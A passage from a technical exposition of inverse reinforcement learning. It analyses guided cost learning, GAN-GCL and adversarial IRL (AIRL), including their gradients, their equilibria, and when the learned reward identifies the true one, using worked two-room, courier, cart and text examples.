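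Guided cost learning, an earlier method, estimates the sum Z by importance sampling, which draws trajectories from another distribution and reweights them. Suppose an expert starts in room 1, makes two moves and stops, earning 1 for each move that ends in room 1, without discounting. The four possible walks have total rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so Z = e² + 2e + 1 = 13.83. A sampler that chooses each move by coin toss takes each walk a quarter of the time. Dividing exp R by 0.25 gives estimates of Z of 29.6, 10.9, 10.9 and 4.0 for the four walks. These average 13.83, but a single estimate can be far off. If the sampler picks walks in proportion to exp R, every walk gives exactly 13.83. The best sampler is therefore a policy trained on the current reward, and guided cost learning keeps training one as the reward changes.

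The classifier does the same calculation. Its score is E_p[log D] + E_q[log(1 − D)]. Putting in the formula for D gives

E_p[R] − log Z + E_q[log q] − Σ (p + q) log(p̃ + q),

and differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters gives

E_p[∂R] − Σ w(τ) p̃(τ) ∂R(τ), with w = (p + q)/(p̃ + q).

This is the likelihood gradient except for the factor w. The factor arises because half of the classifier's samples come from the expert and half from the learner, so their density is (p + q)/2. Correct importance weights would divide by this density, but p is unknown, so the formula substitutes the model p̃ for p. Guided cost learning makes the same substitution. Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives that method's estimate of Z.

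Finn and colleagues are right that the two methods are precisely equivalent, in the sense that the classifier's gradient matches guided cost learning's estimate of the likelihood gradient. The classifier's gradient equals the exact likelihood gradient when p̃ = p, where both are zero. When the learner has fully adapted to the current reward, so that q = p̃, it points in the same direction as the exact gradient but is half the size. Otherwise, the match is approximate.

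The learner's reward is the classifier's log-odds,

log D − log(1 − D) = R(τ) − log Z − log q(τ).

Log Z is a constant for the learner, and the average of −log q(τ) is the entropy of its trajectories, so the learner maximises reward plus entropy, which is what makes it a good sampler. (Fu and colleagues print this reward with its sign reversed in their background section, but correctly in their algorithm.)

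The paper contained no experiments. Fu and colleagues later implemented the method, named it GAN-GCL (generative adversarial network guided cost learning), and found that it learned poorly. They blame the high variance of working with whole trajectories. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) give the same explanation in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The variance is high because probability ratios multiply across steps. In the two-room example, a typical 100-move walk by the expert is about 10,000 times more likely under the expert's policy than under coin-tossing. A classifier can then separate the two policies' walks almost perfectly, and the few ambiguous trajectories dominate the weighted sum.

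### What a perfect trajectory classifier identifies

At the optimum, exp R(τ)/Z = p(τ), so R(τ) equals log p(τ) plus a constant. If the maximum-entropy model describes the expert, the classifier recovers the total reward of every trajectory up to one shared constant, but not how that total is divided between the steps.

The three rewards for the two-room expert in the previous section show how much this leaves open. The first is the true reward, the second rewards only action 1, and the third favours room 2. On any endless walk from room 1, the second reward's discounted total is exactly 1 lower than the true reward's, and the third's is 2 lower. These differences are the same for all walks because the rewards differ by potential shaping, so Z absorbs them and all three rewards give the same discriminator. Yet after the door swap, the three lead to very different behaviour.

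### Random transitions and the myopia objection

Even the totals are correct only if the expert's trajectories really do have probabilities proportional to exp R(τ). A soft-optimal expert meets this condition when transitions are deterministic, the number of steps T is fixed and there is no discounting. Let V_t(s) be the soft value of state s at step t, with V_T = 0. The soft-advantage identity for one step is then

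log π_t(a_t|s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − V_t(s_t).

When we add this up along the trajectory, each value after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving

log p(τ) = Σ r(s_t,a_t) − V_0(s_0).

The soft-optimal expert therefore produces each trajectory from a given start with the same probability that the trajectory model assigns to it, and Z equals exp V_0(s_0). *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the same equivalence for undiscounted problems with a fixed horizon.

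With discounting, the trajectory model and the soft-optimal expert disagree even without randomness. If the trajectory model uses discounted totals, rewards late in a trajectory barely affect its probability. In the two rooms, the model gives action 1 a probability of 0.711 on the first choice but only 0.578 on the eleventh, and the probability approaches 0.5 as the walk continues. The soft-optimal expert discounts from the current step rather than from the start of the walk, so its probability stays at 0.711.

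With random transitions, the identity contains the expected value of the next state instead of its actual value. The sum along a trajectory becomes

Σ log π_t(a_t|s_t) = Σ r(s_t,a_t) − V_0(s_0) − Σ [ V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E V_{t+1} ].

The last sum measures luck, which is how much better the states turned out than the expert could expect when it chose its actions. The expert's action probabilities depend on the total reward minus luck, while the trajectory model uses the total reward, including luck.

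Cao and colleagues object that the trajectory model therefore treats the expert as myopic. Suppose each action in the two rooms fails one time in five and leads to the other room. A policy can produce trajectories with exactly the model's probabilities only if the luck terms vanish on every trajectory. Since any move can end in either room, both rooms must then have the same value. The expert therefore considers only the immediate reward, and π(a|s) is proportional to exp r(s,a).

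Another way to read the model is to take the trajectory distribution as given and derive the action probabilities it implies, as Levine (2018) does in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. The resulting policy accounts for future rewards but is too optimistic, because the value of an action becomes r + log E[exp V(s')] instead of r + E[V(s')]. This is the bias towards risk described in the previous section. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such an agent as implicitly assuming it can influence the dynamics.

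The two readings give different policies. In the table, the expert has one move left in the building where actions are unreliable, and it receives a reward of 1 if it is in room 1 after that move.

| Policy | Probability of action 1 | Chance of room 1 after action 1 | Chance of room 1 after action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-optimal | 0.646 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Implied by the trajectory distribution | 0.639 | 0.916 | 0.405 |
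| Proportional to exp of immediate reward | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 |

The hopeful reading, in the second row, gives nearly the right action probability, but it implies that action 2 has a lucky failure 40% of the time, when an observer in the building would see it fail 20% of the time. The third row has the right transitions but ignores the room that the move leads to. "Myopic" therefore describes the model only if we also require it to use the real transitions.

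Both readings lead to the fix already described, maximum causal entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) adds that this fix stops the learned policy from seeking out states just because they are unpredictable. Levine derives the same soft Bellman equation by allowing only trajectory distributions that follow the true transition rule.

Even with this repair, GAN-GCL does not generally recover the true reward. Finn and colleagues note that with random transitions, the transition probabilities multiply both p̃ and q, so they cancel in the discriminator. The optimal classifier then depends only on the actions, because a lucky slip into room 1 does not help tell the expert from the learner. The true reward counts the slip, so it makes a worse classifier than a score that ignores luck. Cao and colleagues show that, if the score may vary with time, a perfect fit is the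 soft advantage, Q − V, up to a constant at each step. A learner trained on this score in the same environment still copies the expert. But the score equals the true reward, up to those constants, only if the expert's value is the same in every state, so it may give the wrong behaviour once the transitions change.

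## The equilibrium of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

GAN-GCL learned poorly because it classified whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues kept the idea of putting the learner's probabilities into the discriminator, but applied it to one step at a time. AIRL's discriminator looks at a single state and action:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The score f is a learned function, usually a neural network, while π(a|s), the probability that the current learner takes the action, is already known. The discriminator classifies an action as the expert's, meaning D is above 1/2, when exp f gives the action a higher likelihood than π(a|s) does.

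The algorithm is a short loop:

1. Collect the expert's trajectories.
2. Choose a starting policy π and a starting score f.
3. Run the current policy in the environment and record what it does.
4. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to tell the expert's steps from the learner's. Only f changes, and π stays fixed inside the formula.
5. Set the learner's reward to log D − log(1 − D).
6. Improve the policy on this reward with any reinforcement learning method, then return to line 3.

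The reward in line 5 simplifies. Since 1 − D = π/(exp f + π), the ratio D/(1 − D) is exp f/π, and so

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

As in the trajectory version, maximising this reward is the same as maximising f plus an entropy bonus of weight 1, so the optimal policy is the soft-optimal policy for f. Gleave and Toyer point out that the reward is also the sum of two standard rewards from adversarial training, log D and −log(1 − D). The first is always negative, the second is always positive, and they cancel when D is 1/2.

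The two halves of the loop optimize different objectives, so the natural stopping point is an equilibrium. An equilibrium consists of a score and a policy such that the score is the best classifier given the policy, and the policy is soft-optimal for the score.

### One step instead of a whole trajectory

The log-odds of the trajectory classifier are a sum over steps, Σ [f(s,a) − log π(a|s)], plus a constant. AIRL uses each term of this sum as the log-odds for its step. Kang warns that this does not follow from the trajectory formula. The same step can occur at many times and after many histories, so the correct odds for a step also depend on how often the expert and the learner reach the state. AIRL's formula has no separate term for this.

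Kang therefore treats the single-step discriminator as a local surrogate for the trajectory classifier and justifies this by two properties. The discriminator's log-odds give the learner the right objective, which is reward plus entropy. Its gradient has the same form as that of the maximum-entropy likelihood, once a simpler expression replaces a distribution that is hard to compute.

Comparing single actions instead of whole trajectories reduces variance in practice. In the two rooms, the expert's probability for a single action is 1.42 or 0.58 times the coin-tosser's, while the ratio for a 100-move walk is typically around 10,000. Fu and colleagues tested both versions with 50 demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot. AIRL scored 1,239 and GAN-GCL 461, compared with 1,538 for the expert and 1,359 for GAIL.

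### The gradient argument

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL in an appendix by comparing two gradients, leaving out discounting for simplicity. To fit the maximum-entropy model by likelihood, with f as the reward, one would follow

Σ ρ_E ∂f − Σ ρ_f ∂f,

where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy, ρ_f is the occupancy that the model predicts, and ∂f is the derivative of f with respect to its parameters. For the discriminator, the derivative of log D is (1 − D) ∂f and the derivative of log(1 − D) is −D ∂f. Its gradient is therefore

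Σ ρ_E ∂f − Σ (ρ_E + ρ_π) D ∂f.

Now write d_π(s) for the learner's total occupancy of state s, and p̂(s,a) for d_π(s) exp f(s,a). Multiplying the top and bottom of D by d_π(s) gives D = p̂/(p̂ + ρ_π), and the gradient becomes

Σ ρ_E ∂f − Σ w p̂ ∂f, with w = (ρ_E + ρ_π)/(p̂ + ρ_π).

This has the same form as the trajectory version in the previous section. Fu and colleagues state that it matches the likelihood gradient "when π maximizes the policy objective", so that p̂ equals ρ_f. This step holds only when the policy is already optimal for the current score.

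Even an optimal policy is not enough, because a policy that is soft-optimal for f has action probabilities exp(Q − V), where Q and V are the soft values under reward f, while p̂ uses exp f. The two agree only if f is already its own soft advantage. Gleave and Toyer make this condition explicit in a proof for undiscounted problems with deterministic transitions. They show that if f is a soft advantage and π is the matching policy, the discriminator's gradient is half the likelihood gradient. They add that f is not guaranteed to be a soft advantage at any point during training. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) need the same condition in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, for a version of AIRL that allows random transitions.

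For the two gradients to be exactly equal, Kang requires p̂ to match ρ_f and the mixture of expert and learner samples to be consistent with p̂, which makes w equal to 1. Together these conditions imply ρ_E = ρ_f, so the model already fits the expert and both gradients are zero.

The two gradients can differ greatly, as the two-room example shows. Suppose training starts with the score equal to the true reward (1 in room 1 and 0 in room 2) and the learner already a perfect copy of the expert. A likelihood method would change nothing, because the true reward explains the expert's choices perfectly. But the discriminator outputs 0.793 and 0.904 for the two actions in room 1, and 0.584 and 0.776 in room 2. Half of the samples come from the expert and half from the learner, and nothing distinguishes them, so the correct output is 1/2 everywhere. Logistic regression therefore lowers all four scores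 until they reach −0.341 for action 1 and −1.241 for action 2 in both rooms. This removes the difference of 1 between the rooms, which was the only information in the reward.

The gradient argument therefore gives some intuition for AIRL but doesn't prove that it works. A proof has to start from the equilibrium itself.

### The best score against any learner

If the score can take any value for each state and action, the best discriminator is the usual ratio, ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), and its log-odds are log ρ_E − log ρ_π. AIRL's formula makes the log-odds equal to f − log π, so

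f(s,a) − log π(a|s) = log ρ_E(s,a) − log ρ_π(s,a).

Each occupancy is the share of time spent in the state multiplied by the probability of the action: ρ_E = d_E(s) π_E(a|s) and ρ_π = d_π(s) π(a|s). The term log π(a|s) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s)/d_π(s) ).

The first term depends only on the expert, so the discriminator's formula removes the learner's action probabilities from the score, as Fu and colleagues intended. The second term still depends on the learner. It is the difference in how often the expert and the learner reach the state, which is the effect Kang describes. The formula has no other term that can account for this difference, so the score has to include it.

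The table gives the best score when the learner is the coin-tosser and both start in room 1.

| Room | Action | Expert's occupancy | Coin-tosser's occupancy | Log-odds | Best score f | log π_E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.526 | 0.275 | 0.649 | −0.045 | −0.341 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.214 | 0.275 | −0.251 | −0.945 | −1.241 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.185 | 0.225 | −0.196 | −0.889 | −0.341 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.075 | 0.225 | −1.096 | −1.789 | −1.241 |

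Within each room, the scores of the two actions differ by 0.9, as they should. Between the rooms, the score favours room 1 by 0.845. This looks like an estimate of the true difference of 1, but it only reflects the fact that the coin-tosser visits room 1 less than the expert does. Against a learner who visited room 1 too often, the best score would favour room 2. The preference disappears when the learner matches the expert, because then d_E = d_π and

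f(s,a) = log π_E(a|s) = A(s,a).

The first equality holds for any expert. The second is the soft-advantage identity, which requires the expert to be soft-optimal for its true reward.

### Why a perfect copy is an equilibrium

The match is an equilibrium only if the expert's policy is soft-optimal for the score log π_E. The policy is soft-optimal because this score is the trivial reward described earlier, under which the soft value is zero in every state. Gleave and Toyer describe this as the soft advantage being its own soft advantage.

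A direct calculation shows what any other policy would lose. Under the score log π_E, a learner with policy π receives on average

Σ ρ_π(s,a) [ log π_E(a|s) − log π(a|s) ] = −Σ d_π(s) KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_E(·|s) ).

This is never above zero, and is zero only if π agrees with π_E in every state the learner visits. The coin-tosser, for example, loses 0.098 per step, or 0.98 over an infinite horizon. The calculation holds for any transition rule, including random ones.

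GAIL with an entropy bonus does not have this property. In the previous section's choice between two options, a GAIL learner with a bonus of weight 1 settled at a probability of 0.572, compared with the expert's 0.711. The AIRL learner has the same bonus but settles at 0.711. This is because the score is still 0.9 higher for the expert's preferred action when the discriminator outputs 1/2, which exactly offsets the bonus's push towards randomness.

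### Why there is no other equilibrium

Fu and colleagues, and later Gleave and Toyer, rely on Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem on generative adversarial networks for the uniqueness of the match. That theorem assumes a generator trained to raise the discriminator's loss. AIRL's learner maximises log-odds instead, so the result needs its own proof. There is a short proof when the score is unrestricted.

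Take any equilibrium, with learner's occupancy ρ_π. Mixing two valid occupancies gives another valid occupancy, because the conditions that an occupancy must satisfy are linear. The learner could therefore move a small distance ε from its own occupancy towards the expert's, to (1 − ε)ρ_π + ερ_E. With the score held fixed, its objective would change at the rate

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) ( f − log π ).

The move also changes log π inside the average, but this contributes nothing because the probabilities in each state still sum to 1. Since the policy is soft-optimal, no small change can improve it, so the rate is at most zero.

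The score is also the best classifier, so f − log π equals log ρ_E − log ρ_π. Substituting this gives

Σ (ρ_E − ρ_π) log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = KL(ρ_E‖ρ_π) + KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) ≤ 0.

A Kullback–Leibler divergence is never negative, so both divergences must be zero and the two occupancies are equal. The learner's policy therefore equals the expert's in every state the expert reaches, and the score there is log π_E.

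In the two rooms, the coin-tosser's divergences are 0.169 and 0.182. Moving towards the expert would improve its objective at a rate of 0.350, so coin-tossing cannot be an equilibrium. The proof also works if the learner treats the log-odds as a fixed table of rewards, without counting the entropy separately, because a policy that is optimal for such a table earns at least as much reward as the expert would, which gives the same inequality.

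### What the proof assumes

The expert and the learner must visit the same state-action pairs, because otherwise the log-odds are infinite. A learner that is soft-optimal for a finite score takes every action with some positive probability, so an expert who never takes some action breaks this condition. If the expert always walks to room 1, the best score for action 2 is minus infinity, and training can lower that score forever without reaching an equilibrium. In states that neither visits, the score can take any value.

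Both sides must also optimise exactly. The discriminator must find the best classifier for the true occupancies rather than a finite sample, and the learner must find the soft-optimal policy. Kang adds that if the learner has not matched the expert, the score reflects the current contest between learner and discriminator. The coin-tosser's table is an example.

The entropy bonus must have the weight that the formula gives it. Line 6 of the algorithm allows any reinforcement learning method, but some methods add their own entropy bonus. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran AIRL with one of these, soft actor-critic, and found that it imitated the expert much more efficiently. But the log-odds already contain an entropy bonus of weight 1, so an extra bonus of weight α raises the total weight to 1 + α, and a perfect copy is no longer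 an equilibrium. With α = 1, the learner in the two rooms ends up choosing action 1 with probability 0.642 instead of 0.711. If the aim is to copy the expert, the small error from a small α may be worth accepting for faster training.

The proof requires the discriminator's samples to be discounted in the same way as the learner's objective. The occupancies ρ_E and ρ_π come from the learner's objective in one part of the proof and from the classifier in another, and the divergences appear only if both parts use the same occupancies. Fu and colleagues' loss counts all steps equally, while their learner discounts. Matching the expert is still an equilibrium, because a perfect copy has the same occupancy as the expert under any weighting. The proof no longer rules out other equilibria, but there are none in the two rooms when long-run visit frequencies replace discounted ones.

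Without discounting, the loss would also usually be infinite for an endless task. Gleave and Toyer therefore assume that every run eventually enters a final state that it cannot leave, and that the loss counts only the steps before it. Training then excludes the final state, so the discriminator cannot learn a reward for it. Many programs implicitly set that reward to zero, which can determine how the learner behaves. In the hopping-robot task, for example, a fixed positive reward for every step until the robot falls is enough to produce competent-looking hopping, whatever the demonstrations contain. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length to avoid this problem.

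Finally, the score must be flexible enough to equal log π_E. A score that depends only on the state is not flexible enough, even when the true reward also depends only on the state. Suppose the learner in the two rooms already copies the expert and the score can depend only on the room. The expert's action probabilities are the same in both rooms, so the best score is also the same in both. The learner's best response to a constant score is to choose each action with equal probability, so copying the expert is not an equilibrium. Fu and colleagues' structured score, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), avoids this problem when transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, but it generally cannot equal log π_E when transitions are random.

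### Which divergence the learner reduces

The same algebra shows what the learner is minimising before it reaches the equilibrium. Against the best discriminator, its average reward is

Σ ρ_π log(ρ_E/ρ_π) = −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E).

In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) conclude that AIRL imitates the expert by minimising this "reverse" divergence, while GAIL, apart from its entropy bonus, minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Training a policy directly to predict the expert's actions minimises a forward divergence, KL(π_E‖π), averaged over the states in the demonstrations.

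All these divergences are zero at a perfect match, so the choice matters only when the learner can't match the expert exactly. Suppose half of an expert's drives pass a tree on the left and half on the right, and the learner can't reproduce this split. If the learner always goes left, the reverse divergence is finite (log 2, or about 0.693) because the learner does nothing the expert wouldn't do, but the forward divergence is infinite because the learner never goes right. A learner that minimises the forward divergence will therefore spread its choices to cover both sides, and may steer into the tree. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue for the reverse divergence on these grounds. In many tasks it is enough to imitate one of the expert's ways of acting, and they show that direct prediction and GAIL often blend several ways into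 something the expert would never do.

This may not be the main reason that adversarial methods outperform direct prediction. To separate the two explanations, Ghasemipour and colleagues built a version of AIRL that minimises the forward divergence between occupancies. They attribute most of the advantage to matching the states the expert visits, which direct prediction does not attempt.

The reverse-divergence interpretation is exact for small policy updates with a freshly trained discriminator, because the learner then follows the gradient of −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). It is not exact for large updates, because the learner treats the score as fixed even though the best score changes with the learner's behaviour. If the coin-tosser fully optimises the score in the table before the discriminator is retrained, it will take action 1 with probability 0.840, compared with the expert's 0.711.

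The appendix to Fu and colleagues' paper describes the match as the "global minimum of the discriminator objective". This wording is loose, because the paper defines the discriminator's objective as a classification loss to be minimised. Gleave and Toyer give the lowest loss that any discriminator can achieve against a given learner as log 4 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancies. This loss is 1.301 against the coin-tosser and reaches its maximum, log 4 or 1.386, at the match, where the discriminator can do no better than guess. Its negative is therefore minimised at the match.

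The slip doesn't affect the conclusion that f = log π_E, but it could mislead someone watching a training run. A low discriminator loss means the imitation is still poor. A high loss is weak evidence of a good imitation, because a badly trained discriminator also has a high loss.

### What the equilibrium identifies

At the equilibrium, the score contains only the expert's log choice probabilities. Kang notes that the Hotz–Miller inversion starts from the same information, which economists estimate directly from the data. Since π = π_E there, the score is also the logarithm of the trained learner's policy, so anyone who has the learner can calculate the score without the discriminator.

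The proof holds for any expert who takes every action with nonzero probability, so reaching the equilibrium does not imply that the expert follows the soft-optimal model. If the expert does follow that model, the score is the expert's soft advantage. Fu and colleagues call this a "heavily *entangled* reward" because its value for each action depends on what is optimal in the training environment. All three rewards given earlier for the two-room expert, including the one that favors room 2, lead to the same equilibrium score.

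## From soft advantage to reward when the environment is deterministic

At equilibrium, AIRL's score is log π_E, the trivial reward described earlier. This score gives every state a soft value of zero under any transition rule, so a learner trained on it in a new environment repeats the expert's old policy.

After the door swap in the two rooms, such a learner still takes action 1 with probability 0.711, although that action now leads to room 2. Starting in room 1, it earns a total discounted true reward of 3.60, compared with 7.40 for an expert who adapts to the swap and 5.50 for a learner that chooses actions by coin toss.

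### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of transition rules, if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every rule in the set. The soft advantage meets this definition if the set contains only the original building's rules, but not if it also contains the rules for the building with swapped doors.

Their Theorem 5.2 states that if the true reward depends only on the state, a reward that is disentangled for all transition rules must also depend only on the state. Their argument uses a three-state example without discounting. From state S, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B, and the only move from A or B is back to S. The true reward is 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. A second reward gives the same values one step earlier, 1 for action a and −1 for action b.

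| State | Action | Next state | True reward | Reward paid early | Next state after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | a | A | 0 | 1 | B |
| S | b | B | 0 | −1 | A |
| A | return | S | 1 | 0 | S |
| B | return | S | −1 | 0 | S |

The two rewards differ by potential shaping, with Φ = 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S. Each round trip through A earns 1 under both, so the best policy is to keep taking action a. But if the two actions swap destinations, the early reward still gives 1 for action a. A learner that follows it repeatedly visits B and loses 1 in true reward on each trip.

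If the true reward depends only on the state, a disentangled reward cannot favour one action over another in the same state. To see why, take an environment in which all the actions in a state lead to the same next state. A soft-optimal expert has no reason to prefer any action, so it chooses evenly. A reward r'(s,a) that is higher for one action than for another would make the learner favour that action, so it would not be disentangled.

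The theorem is too strong for rewards that depend on the next state, since some of these are disentangled without being state-only. For example, by Ng and colleagues' theorem, r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) has the same optimal policies as r(s) under every transition rule, because the shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches.

### A score in two parts

A score that depends only on the state cannot equal log π_E, as the previous section showed. Fu and colleagues therefore build the score from two functions of the state:

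f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s).

The reward head g and the shaping head h are usually neural networks trained together inside the discriminator. After training, the user keeps g as the reward and discards h.

The formula copies the structure of the soft advantage. With deterministic transitions and a state-only reward, Q(s,a) is r(s) + γV(s'), so

log π_E(a|s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V therefore makes the score exactly right.

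The two-part score can also represent the best unrestricted score before the learner matches the expert. Against any learner, that score is log π_E + log(d_E/d_π), where d_E and d_π are the shares of time that the expert and the learner spend in the state. The extra term depends only on the state, so g can absorb it, and the earlier proof that there is no other equilibrium still holds. But absorbing this term makes g wrong until the learner matches the expert. Against the coin-tosser, the best classifier's g is 1.845 higher in room 1 than in room 2, while the true difference is 1. Kang therefore lists an exact equilibrium among the conditions for recovering a reward.

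At the equilibrium in the two rooms, the score equals log π_E for each of the four possible moves:

- from room 1 to room 1: g(1) + 0.9h(1) − h(1) = −0.341
- from room 1 to room 2: g(1) + 0.9h(2) − h(1) = −1.241
- from room 2 to room 1: g(2) + 0.9h(1) − h(2) = −0.341
- from room 2 to room 2: g(2) + 0.9h(2) − h(2) = −1.241

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes g(1) and leaves 0.9[h(1) − h(2)] = 0.9, so h(1) − h(2) = 1. Subtracting the third from the first gives g(1) − g(2) = h(1) − h(2), so the reward in room 1 is 1 higher than in room 2. The levels of g and h remain free. Setting h(2) = 0, for instance, gives g = −0.241 in room 1 and −1.241 in room 2. A learner trained on these rewards after the door swap takes action 2 with probability 0.711, as the expert would.

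### When the split is unique

The calculation worked because the expert could reach both rooms from the same room, so choosing between them meant comparing h(1) with h(2). Fu and colleagues turn this into a general condition called decomposability. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If x is linked to y and y to z, then x is also linked to z. An environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other. Gleave and Toyer warn that the condition can be counterintuitive. A state that leads to another is not necessarily linked to it.

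The proof rests on a separation lemma. Suppose that u and v are functions of the state and that

u(s) + v(s') = 0

for every possible move from s to s'. In a decomposable environment, both functions must be constant. If s can lead to either x or y, then v(x) and v(y) both equal −u(s), so they equal each other. Linked states therefore have the same v, and all states are linked, so v is a constant. Then u is minus that constant in every state.

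Now suppose that the true reward depends only on the state, that transitions are deterministic, and that training has reached the equilibrium. Write Δ(s) for h(s) − V(s) and δ(s) for g(s) − r(s), the errors in the two heads. The score and the soft advantage are equal for every possible move:

g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s).

Moving everything to one side gives

[δ(s) − Δ(s)] + γΔ(s') = 0,

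which has the form of the lemma, with u = δ − Δ and v = γΔ. So Δ is some constant c, and δ(s) = c − γc. In other words,

h(s) = V(s) + c and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

This is Kang's more careful version of Theorem C.1 from Fu and colleagues. The original has an unspecified constant in each equation, but one constant determines the other. In the two rooms, choosing h(2) = 0 sets c to −12.41, which lowers both rewards by 1.241.

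Kang also states explicitly that every state must be the successor of some state. Gleave and Toyer note in a footnote that decomposability implies this, since a state that nothing leads to has no links. The entrance hall described earlier fails this requirement because nobody can re-enter it. The value h(hall) appears only in the difference g(hall) − h(hall), so raising g(hall) and h(hall) by the same amount leaves the score unchanged.

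The discount factor γ must also be above zero. An expert with γ = 0 ignores where its actions lead, so if its reward depends only on the current state, it chooses all actions with equal probability and its behavior gives no information about the reward.

For state-only rewards and deterministic transitions, decomposability is necessary as well as sufficient. If the links divide the states into separate groups, h can be wrong by a different constant in each group. All the successors of a given state are in the same group, so the error in γh(s') is the same whichever action the expert takes. g(s) can cancel that error, which gives a different reward that fits just as well. Fu and colleagues also state a version of the theorem for random transitions, where decomposability is not enough.

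None of this depends on adversarial training. Gleave and Toyer prove separately that two state-only rewards with the same soft-optimal policy differ only by a constant in a deterministic, decomposable environment. An observer who has estimated the expert's action probabilities by counting could solve the same linear equations without training a discriminator. AIRL offers a way to approximate the solution when there are too many states to estimate those probabilities by counting.

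With finite data, the links must also appear in the demonstrations. If an expert could move from one state to either of two others but moved to the same one in every demonstration, the data provide no comparison between those two. A neural network will still output a reward for both, but it will be extrapolating.

### Alternating layers

A courier alternates between picking up at P1 or P2 and delivering to D1 or D2. After any pick-up the courier can choose either delivery point, and after any delivery either pick-up point. P1 and P2 share a predecessor, and so do D1 and D2, but no state leads to both a pick-up and a delivery. The links therefore divide the states into two groups, each with its own constant.

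If h is wrong by c at the pick-ups and by k at the deliveries, g is wrong by c − γk at the pick-ups and by k − γc at the deliveries. We can choose c and k to make these errors any two numbers. The courier's behaviour shows which pick-up and which delivery it prefers, but not whether it likes pick-ups more than deliveries, because it has never had that choice.

Suppose the true rewards are 1 at P1 and D1 and 0 at P2 and D2. AIRL could equally well return 5 for P1, 4 for P2, 1 for D1 and 0 for D2, and nothing in the original environment would reveal the mistake. If a new rule then lets the courier go from any point to any point, it chooses pick-ups half the time under the true reward and 97% of the time under the learned reward.

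Cao and colleagues describe the same problem for longer rotations, where the process visits groups of states in a fixed order. Adding c to the rewards in one group and subtracting c/γ from those in the next does not affect behaviour. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a grid on which every action moves the agent to an adjacent square. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so the agent never chooses between a black square and a white one.

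The remedy is to let the agent stay where it is. If the courier can repeat a pick-up at P1, then P1 leads to itself, D1 and D2, and this one self-loop links all four points. We can then compare pick-ups with deliveries by how often the courier repeats P1 instead of moving on. Fu and colleagues suggest adding a self-loop to every state. This makes any environment decomposable if its states are all connected, because each state is then a predecessor of both itself and every state it leads to, which links them.

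Zhang and colleagues argue that AIRL cannot recover the reward in some decomposable environments. By the theorem above, this cannot happen when transitions are deterministic and the score has the two-part form. In place of decomposability, they propose requiring the matrix P − I to have rank one less than the number of states, where P holds the transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. This condition is not sufficient, because the courier's original environment satisfies it, with four states and a rank of three, but pick-ups and deliveries still have separate constants.

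### Positions and speeds

Fu and colleagues write that all the environments in their experiments, including simulated robots, are decomposable. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether the standard robot and Atari benchmarks are decomposable. A simple physical system gives some reason to doubt that they are.

A cart on a straight track has position x and speed v. At each step its position becomes x + v, and the driver's push changes its speed but not its next position. All the successors of a state therefore have the same position, so states at different positions are never linked, and each position has its own constant. The environment has self-loops because the cart can stand still, but they occur only at speed zero, where the next states still all have the same position.

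To illustrate the ambiguity, suppose γ = 0.9 and one driver's reward is the cart's position x, while another's is 9v, where v is the cart's speed. On any run, their discounted totals differ by ten times the starting position, which neither driver can change. They therefore drive identically, and we can't tell them apart from records of their driving on this track. If someone puts the cart on rollers, so that its wheels turn but it stays in place, the driver who values speed keeps accelerating, while the driver who values position has no reason to.

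The same failure occurs whenever the next state is a linear function of the state and the controls, unless there are as many independent controls as state variables. Simulated robots typically have fewer controls than state variables, because each joint has a position and a speed but at most one motor. Their motion isn't linear, so decomposability may still hold in the benchmarks, but it needs checking, even in environments where the agent can move freely.

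### Text and other trees

When a program writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token, so transitions are deterministic. But each text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so it is linked only to its siblings, the texts that differ from it only in the last token. Each group of siblings therefore has its own constant.

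Suppose a writer must produce two words, the first "very" or "not" and the second "good" or "bad". The true reward, which is not discounted, is 2 for "very good", 1 for "not bad" and 0 for the other two finished texts, and the first word earns nothing by itself. A second reward is the same except that it adds 5 for starting with "very" and subtracts 5 when a text that starts with "very" is finished. Each of the four texts has the same total under both rewards, so the writer makes the same choices at both steps under either reward.

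Now suppose the writer may stop after one word. Under the true reward, a soft-optimal writer produces the single word "very" 7% of the time. Under the second reward it does so 92% of the time, because it receives the 5 and stops before the 5 is subtracted.

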